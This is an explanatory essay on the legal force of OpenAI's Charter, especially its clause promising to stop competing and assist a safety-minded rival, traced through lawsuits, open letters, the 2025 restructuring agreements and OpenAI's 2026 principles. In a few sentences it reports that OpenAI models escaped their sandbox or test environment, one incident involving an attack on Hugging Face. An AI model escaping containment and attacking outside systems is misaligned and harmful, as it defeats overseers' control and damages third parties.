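In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to hand its operations to a public benefit corporation and leave the nonprofit with shares and charitable projects. The following April, twelve former employees asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They submitted an amicus brief, which offers a court information or arguments from outsiders, through the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. Most of the twelve had worked on AI safety or policy, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025).

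The former employees described the Charter as part of a bargain. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that, according to them, the mission and the nonprofit's control were central to their decision to join, and OpenAI used its governance to recruit people who worried about safety. Some had turned down offers from Google or Anthropic. If that is right, the Charter had already helped OpenAI recruit staff, and the company was now proposing to keep that benefit while giving up the control that had made its promises believable. Hao's earlier report on pay supports the claim that OpenAI took the Charter seriously in managing its staff day to day.

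They argued that under the new plan OpenAI could "no longer credibly commit" to the stop-and-assist clause. A nonprofit board can give up a profitable business if its charitable purpose requires it. Controlling shareholders would lose most of their investment if they stopped competing and might still win if they kept going, so they would have a strong incentive to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety". A leading rival would know this, and would have little reason to slow down even if OpenAI repeated the promise in full.

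This seems right, but nonprofit control alone was never enough to make the clause credible. Microsoft reportedly had its veto, and in 2023 the employees had shown that they could defeat the board. Nonprofit control did make it possible for OpenAI to keep the promise, and the former employees were asking the court to preserve that possibility.

One of the twelve, Todor Markov, wrote in a declaration filed with the brief that Altman had lied to employees about agreements that forbade departing staff to criticise the company. Markov concluded that OpenAI had used the Charter as a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic people, while it provided "no real check" on the pursuit of AGI. This conflicts somewhat with the rest of the brief, because if the Charter had never restrained anyone, the restructuring would remove less than the others feared. Both complaints could still be true, since a later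 board might want to enforce a promise that earlier leaders ignored.

Markov worked at Anthropic by then, which might suggest bias, but he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose a lot if Musk won. OpenAI did not directly answer the allegations about Altman. Its spokesperson said that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that the company was adopting the same structure as Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked. This did not address the point about credibility, because the nonprofit could survive without controlling anything, and the former employees were complaining about who would control the new corporation.

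Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to admit the brief. She wrote that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues in the motions to dismiss Musk's claims. At that stage a court assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether the claims would succeed in law, so further accounts of the facts from twelve former employees were of little use. The judge did not rule on whether they were telling the truth.

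### The open letter and OpenAI's defence

Fortune reported that several of the same people signed the letter Not for Private Gain less than two weeks after the brief. Other signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart. The signatories addressed the letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had powers to act for the public that private critics lacked.

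The signatories relied mainly on the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation and used the Charter to show how OpenAI had understood its own purpose. They listed the stop-and-assist clause among six safeguards that the restructuring put at risk, and marked its future as "unknown" because OpenAI had not said whether the new corporation would honour it. They asked the attorneys general to make sure the corporation did.

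Not for Private Gain also used the clause against OpenAI's main reason for restructuring, that it needed a conventional structure to compete for investors and staff. The letter replied that competing was only one way to serve the mission. Even if an American company had to build AGI before a Chinese one, as OpenAI had argued to the White House, OpenAI could lend its computing power, staff and technology to another American lab. The signatories then asked whether OpenAI thought its rivals were not "mission aligned" and, if so, why. If OpenAI called a rival aligned, it would weaken its case that it had to win, and if it called none of them aligned, the clause would apply to nobody.

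On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later it defended the revised plan in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general answering a separate petition from nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders. Under this plan, the nonprofit alone would appoint the new corporation's directors, could remove them at any time, and would have to consent to any sale or change of mission. This met much of the former employees' objection. OpenAI also quoted their rejected brief, which called the existing structure a "fundamental safeguard", to support the arrangement it had made in 2019.

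OpenAI also quoted the Charter, which critics had used to argue that the company need not win. It cited the line that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to argue that it had to keep up. It said investors had declined to fund it because of its unusual structure, while Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year and Google $75 billion. It warned that if it didn't raise more capital, companies that "lack a charitable mission" might develop AGI instead.

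The text supports both readings. But OpenAI's warning came close to defining a "value-aligned" project as one with a charitable mission in the legal sense. Hardly any leading lab has such a mission, so under that definition the clause would almost never require OpenAI to stand aside. Anthropic, the most likely candidate, is a public benefit corporation, the same structure OpenAI's spokesperson had cited a month earlier as reassurance about OpenAI.

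### Shared limits instead of standing aside

By late 2026 OpenAI's leaders were proposing a different remedy for the race the Charter had warned about. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and Brockman called for AI labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may become relative to humans. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, and a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold.

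The proposal followed a pause in OpenAI's frontier training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused this training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's post dates a pause to September and attributes it to a similar escape. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and argued that labs need shared rules so that the cautious ones don't fall behind.

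In the Charter, OpenAI had accepted that burden only for itself. Under the new proposal, every leading lab would accept the same limit and keep its position relative to the others. This avoids some of the clause's worst problems. Nobody would have to decide which lab is ahead or whose values are good enough. The third lab, whose presence makes a single lab's withdrawal nearly useless, would have to wait with everyone else. In the earlier example, the leader could test for its full 12 months.

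OpenAI also suggested perplexity as a common measure, whereas the Charter's trigger depends on private forecasts. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text, and lower is better. OpenAI reported in 2019 that GPT-2 scored 8.6 on one test, roughly as uncertain as choosing between eight or nine equally likely words, and put people at about 1 to 2. Other labs can check such a score if they agree on the text. Perplexity is a less certain guide to what a system can do once it has tools and can act for days, so a lab might make its agents more dangerous without much change in their perplexity.

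OpenAI can keep the Charter's promise to stop competing without other labs' agreement, but a shared limit needs almost every lab to take part, because any lab that refuses can overtake those that accept. Unless governments set the limits, an agreement between competitors to restrict what they build also raises the same competition law problems as the Charter's clause, on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had called for national and international standards in September, and these would be the more promising route.

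The two remedies also rest on different views of competition. The Charter treats a late-stage race as dangerous enough that two labs should combine their efforts. In the November post, Altman and Brockman wrote that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", which is a reason to keep several labs going. In 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond* had suggested a similar remedy to theirs, in which leading labs might agree to limit the growth of computing power. But OpenAI made that suggestion alongside the stop-and-assist clause, which it left out of its 2026 principles.

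Hours before the post appeared, Amodei had called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. It did so without waiting for an agreement, though the delay would have put it at less of a competitive disadvantage if a rival had also slowed down.

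Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed OpenAI's proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, since a threshold that labs could not pass without proof of safety would restrain them. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to labs that broke the rules. Until the labs or their governments settle those points, the proposal doesn't require OpenAI to stop anything.

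## What legal force the Charter has had

### From policy to contract

When OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018, it was a statement of policy that the nonprofit's board could rewrite at any time. The directors' legal duty was to the purpose in OpenAI's *Certificate of Incorporation*, which the founders had filed in Delaware in 2015. In the version that Not For Private Gain quoted in 2025, that purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity rather than to advance "the private gain of any person".

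Delaware's attorney general could enforce that purpose for the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity" according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). But an attorney general who thought OpenAI was ignoring the Charter's stop-and-assist clause would have had to argue that ignoring it defeated the nonprofit's purpose, perhaps citing the Charter as evidence of how OpenAI's leaders understood that purpose.

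OpenAI gave the Charter more force in March 2019, when it set up a for-profit arm to raise money. OpenAI (2019) said the new company's "primary fiduciary obligation is to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter". Investors and employees signed agreements that this obligation came first, even if it cost them their whole stake, and the paperwork opened with this warning in a purple box. The announcement also restated the stop-and-assist clause more bluntly, saying that OpenAI was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors got nothing, whereas the Charter mentions neither mergers nor investors.

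The operating agreement, the contract that governed the for-profit company, had similar wording. OpenAI published only an excerpt, which Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted in a May letter to the attorneys general. According to the excerpt, the company's duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

The contract protected leaders who wanted to keep the promise to stop competing and help a rival. If they had done so and investors had lost everything, the investors would have had a weak case, since they had accepted that risk in writing. The contract did much less to compel unwilling leaders. The excerpt ranks the Charter's principles above profit but not above one another, so a board that preferred to keep competing could have cited the principle of technical leadership. The rival was not a party to the contract and could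 hardly have sued to enforce it.

The nonprofit's directors had the power to make the company obey the Charter, because the nonprofit wholly owned the entity that managed the company. Only directors without a financial stake could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, as they surely would in a decision to stop competing with another project. The attorneys general supervised the nonprofit's directors and could influence the company's decisions through them. Microsoft's reported veto over mergers fits awkwardly with this arrangement, because it would have let one investor block a step that every investor had agreed might leave them with nothing.

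### What the 2025 agreements require

When the PBC took over OpenAI's business in October 2025, it did not keep the operating agreement's rule that the Charter's principles came before profit. The Charter's legal standing now depends mainly on the restructuring agreements. According to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by the campaigners at Not For Private Gain, these agreements required the PBC to adopt the Charter. Their September 2026 review of OpenAI's compliance described this requirement using "adopt" in one place and "publishes" in another (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

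Under paragraph 4 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The only act this sentence plainly requires is publication. But its second half describes how the PBC will behave, and it is among the representations on which the attorney general, Rob Bonta, expressly relied in agreeing not to object. If the PBC abandoned the principles but left the Charter online, Bonta could argue that OpenAI's representation had turned out to be false. That would be harder to prove than a failure to publish, because OpenAI could nearly always point to some principle it was still following.

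The Delaware Department of Justice used stronger words in its press release, listing "the PBC using the principles" among OpenAI's commitments. Not For Private Gain cites paragraph 3 of Delaware's statement for the same wording as California's, so the release may be only a loose paraphrase. Still, Delaware's officials seem to have wanted more than a promise to keep the Charter online. An attorney in the office told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got", and OpenAI would have conceded little by agreeing to keep up a page that had already been online for seven years.

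California's agreement does not include the Charter's text or mention amendments to it. The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the PBC's mission, but OpenAI does not have to give notice before it edits the Charter. Bonta could argue that the agreement refers to the Charter as it stood in October 2025, while OpenAI could argue that it refers to whatever version is at the web address.

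The stop-and-assist clause is also missing from the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain argues that it would have to be there to bind the PBC legally. In May 2025 the group asked for a certificate that put the mission and the Charter above all other interests. The attorneys general obtained a narrower rule, under which the PBC's directors may consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security issues. The rule does not mention the Charter.

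A company can also bind itself by contract, but the California agreement is between Attorney General Bonta and the nonprofit, which made promises about what its subsidiary, the PBC, would do. If the PBC ignored the Charter, Bonta's most direct route would be to press the nonprofit to make it comply.

### Invoking the clause today

Suppose the PBC's directors conclude that a careful rival is about to build AGI first. Under California's agreement, what they need from others depends on how they want to keep the promise:

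| Way of keeping the promise | Nonprofit's written approval? | 21 days' notice to the attorney general? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training frontier models | No | No |
| Lend researchers to the rival | No | No |
| Sell the rival material assets | Yes | Only if control of the PBC changes |
| Merge under the rival's control | Yes | Yes |

A merger would take the longest. The nonprofit would have to send Attorney General Bonta all the material facts at least 21 days before consenting, and he could hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The agreement gives him no veto, so he would have to go to court to stop the merger. Delaware law also ordinarily requires stockholders to vote on a merger. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit held 26% of the PBC's stock when the restructuring closed and Microsoft held about 27%, so the nonprofit would probably need other investors' votes.

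Three weeks is short compared with a two-year forecast, so a willing board could complete these steps in time. It would be harder to force a board to act against its wishes. The nonprofit can replace the PBC's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, but OpenAI could keep training models without releasing them. The committee also has an "effective approval right" over the PBC's safety-related actions, which lets it block actions but doesn't let it provide assistance to a rival.

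The directors' duties depend on whether standing aside would count as a safety and security decision. If it does, they may not consider stockholders' losses. Otherwise, they must balance stockholders' returns against the mission and the interests of other people the company affects, and could lawfully decide that the losses would be too great. Not For Private Gain pointed out in its review that OpenAI has not publicly explained what it thinks "safety and security" covers.

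The Charter itself is good evidence that this counts as a safety decision, since the clause appears under the principle of long-term safety and is meant to prevent a race without adequate precautions. OpenAI could reply that the committee's written remit covers only how the company develops and deploys its own models, and that giving up a business is about as commercial as a board decision can be. That reply is weak, because if directors could treat a safety measure as commercial whenever it cost a lot, the rule would cover only cheap precautions.

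Even then, the directors would have to consider the mission, not the Charter. They could honestly conclude that OpenAI would serve the mission better by continuing to compete.

### Who can enforce it

The attorneys general are the only outsiders with a realistic way to enforce the Charter. California can take a dispute over its agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's written consent. Both attorneys general can also act against the nonprofit's directors for neglecting the mission, for instance by keeping PBC directors in office who undermine it. A rival waiting for OpenAI's help, a ChatGPT user or a former employee can only complain to an attorney general.

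Stockholders have a right to sue, but it doesn't help much. Delaware law lets stockholders who together own at least 2% of an unlisted PBC sue if its directors fail to balance the public benefit against profit. At the $852 billion valuation of March 2026, 2% of OpenAI's PBC was worth about $17 billion. Not For Private Gain found in 2025 that no reported case had enforced a Delaware PBC's public benefit. Investors would also have little reason to enforce a promise to give up their own profits.

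The nonprofit could act faster than any court, but largely the same people sit on its board and the PBC's. In early September 2026, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors were also on the PBC's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano then joined only the nonprofit's board, so two of its eleven directors were not on the PBC's. *OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 assessment by critics of the restructuring, noted that Christiano's appointment met the agreement's minimum about six weeks before the deadline. OpenAI says it shares directors partly "to avoid fragmented governance".

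Nine people are directors of both the nonprofit and the PBC, so if they wanted to invoke the clause, they could propose a merger in one meeting and approve it in the next. But if they didn't want to, the overlap would remove most of the check, because they would have to decide, as nonprofit directors, to replace themselves as PBC directors. Todor Markov, one of the former employees behind the rejected court brief, was a little more hopeful in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. The nonprofit's directors still owe a duty to the mission, which gives the attorneys general something to enforce. However, a state would have to show that directors had neglected the mission, not merely that they had judged it differently.

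The nonprofit also has a lot of money at stake. Not For Private Gain valued the nonprofit's shares at close to $200 billion in September 2026, and the nonprofit will receive more if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Its directors could plausibly tell themselves that standing aside would prevent more good than it achieved.

Other stockholders can't appoint any of the PBC's directors, but a two-thirds vote of the shares can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If the nonprofit, which holds 26%, opposed a removal, it would need the votes of about 90% of the other shares. Directors who wanted to stand aside therefore face a fairly small risk of removal, though the risk would grow if new share issues diluted the nonprofit's stake.

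Zico Kolter, chair of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and had met no pushback. Two months later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain cited the attack when it rated the PBC "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule. It also found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members had dedicated staff, without whom they would struggle to judge how close a rival was to AGI. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, California's attorney general is investigating the attack, and the result may show how firmly the state intends to police OpenAI.

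### Musk v. Altman

The best-known lawsuit over OpenAI's founding promises did not settle what the Charter requires. Musk sued in federal court in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business for private gain. Obsolete reported before the trial that the judge thought she could have blocked the restructuring if Musk had standing (the right to bring the claim). In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late.

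A jury can find that Musk sued too late whether or not it thinks the defendants betrayed the charity, so a later court cannot infer from that finding whether OpenAI's promises were binding or whether OpenAI broke them. Musk's case also largely concerned what the founders had told a donor before the Charter existed. The finding poses little problem for the attorneys general, because the delay was Musk's and the agreements they would enforce date only from October 2025.

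### The 2026 principles

In April 2026 Altman published five new principles for OpenAI, leaving its mission unchanged. The first principle, "Democratization", corresponds to the Charter's promise not to help anyone unduly concentrate power, but the list omits the promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival and start assisting it. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found the new text more personal and political than the Charter, and more focused on the present than on a future AGI. This change in focus may partly explain the omission, since the promise concerns only the last stage before AGI.

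In May 2025, OpenAI gave a related explanation for ending its caps on investors' returns. It said the caps had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many AGI companies. The same reasoning counts against the clause, which does less good when many companies are competing. But OpenAI was explaining a change to investors' returns, so this is weak evidence of why it left out the clause.

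Publishing the principles did not repeal the Charter. California's agreement names the Charter and has no provision for replacing it with a later statement. But in June, OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public policy agenda that five "core principles" guided its work, and it cited the new principles but not the Charter. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 4 of the agreement, which says the Charter describes the principles the PBC "will use". OpenAI could say that it uses both, since leaving a promise out of a new document doesn't withdraw it, but then it should be willing to confirm the promise when asked.

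In September, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the clause intact. Not For Private Gain rated the company compliant on that point, but added that OpenAI had said little publicly about how it now regarded the obligation.

### The annual report and the share listing

The restructuring agreements require the PBC to report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. It had published no report by September 2026, and none appears to have come out by early December, although the first anniversary of the restructuring passed on October 28. California's agreement sets no date for the first report, so a short delay may not be a breach. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to use the report to confirm that it still stands by the clause and to describe how it has prepared to carry it out, but the agreement doesn't require the report to mention the clause.

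OpenAI may have to disclose more when it sells shares to the public, which its finance chief told employees in August would happen in 2027 or sooner. The nonprofit could keep control after a listing. It can appoint the PBC's directors as long as it holds a special class of shares, which only its own board can decide to give up. The PBC ordinarily can't issue other shares with votes for directors unless the nonprofit approves.

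If OpenAI listed its shares, many more investors could sue. Delaware normally requires investors to hold 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares to sue over how it balances profit and public benefit, but if the company is listed, $2 million worth is enough when that is less. Most of these investors would presumably sue because OpenAI had given up profit, not because it had refused to. American securities law would also require OpenAI to warn buyers about material risks, and its promise to stop competing when a rival nears AGI would very likely count as one. To describe that risk properly, OpenAI would probably have to say whether it still intends to keep the promise.
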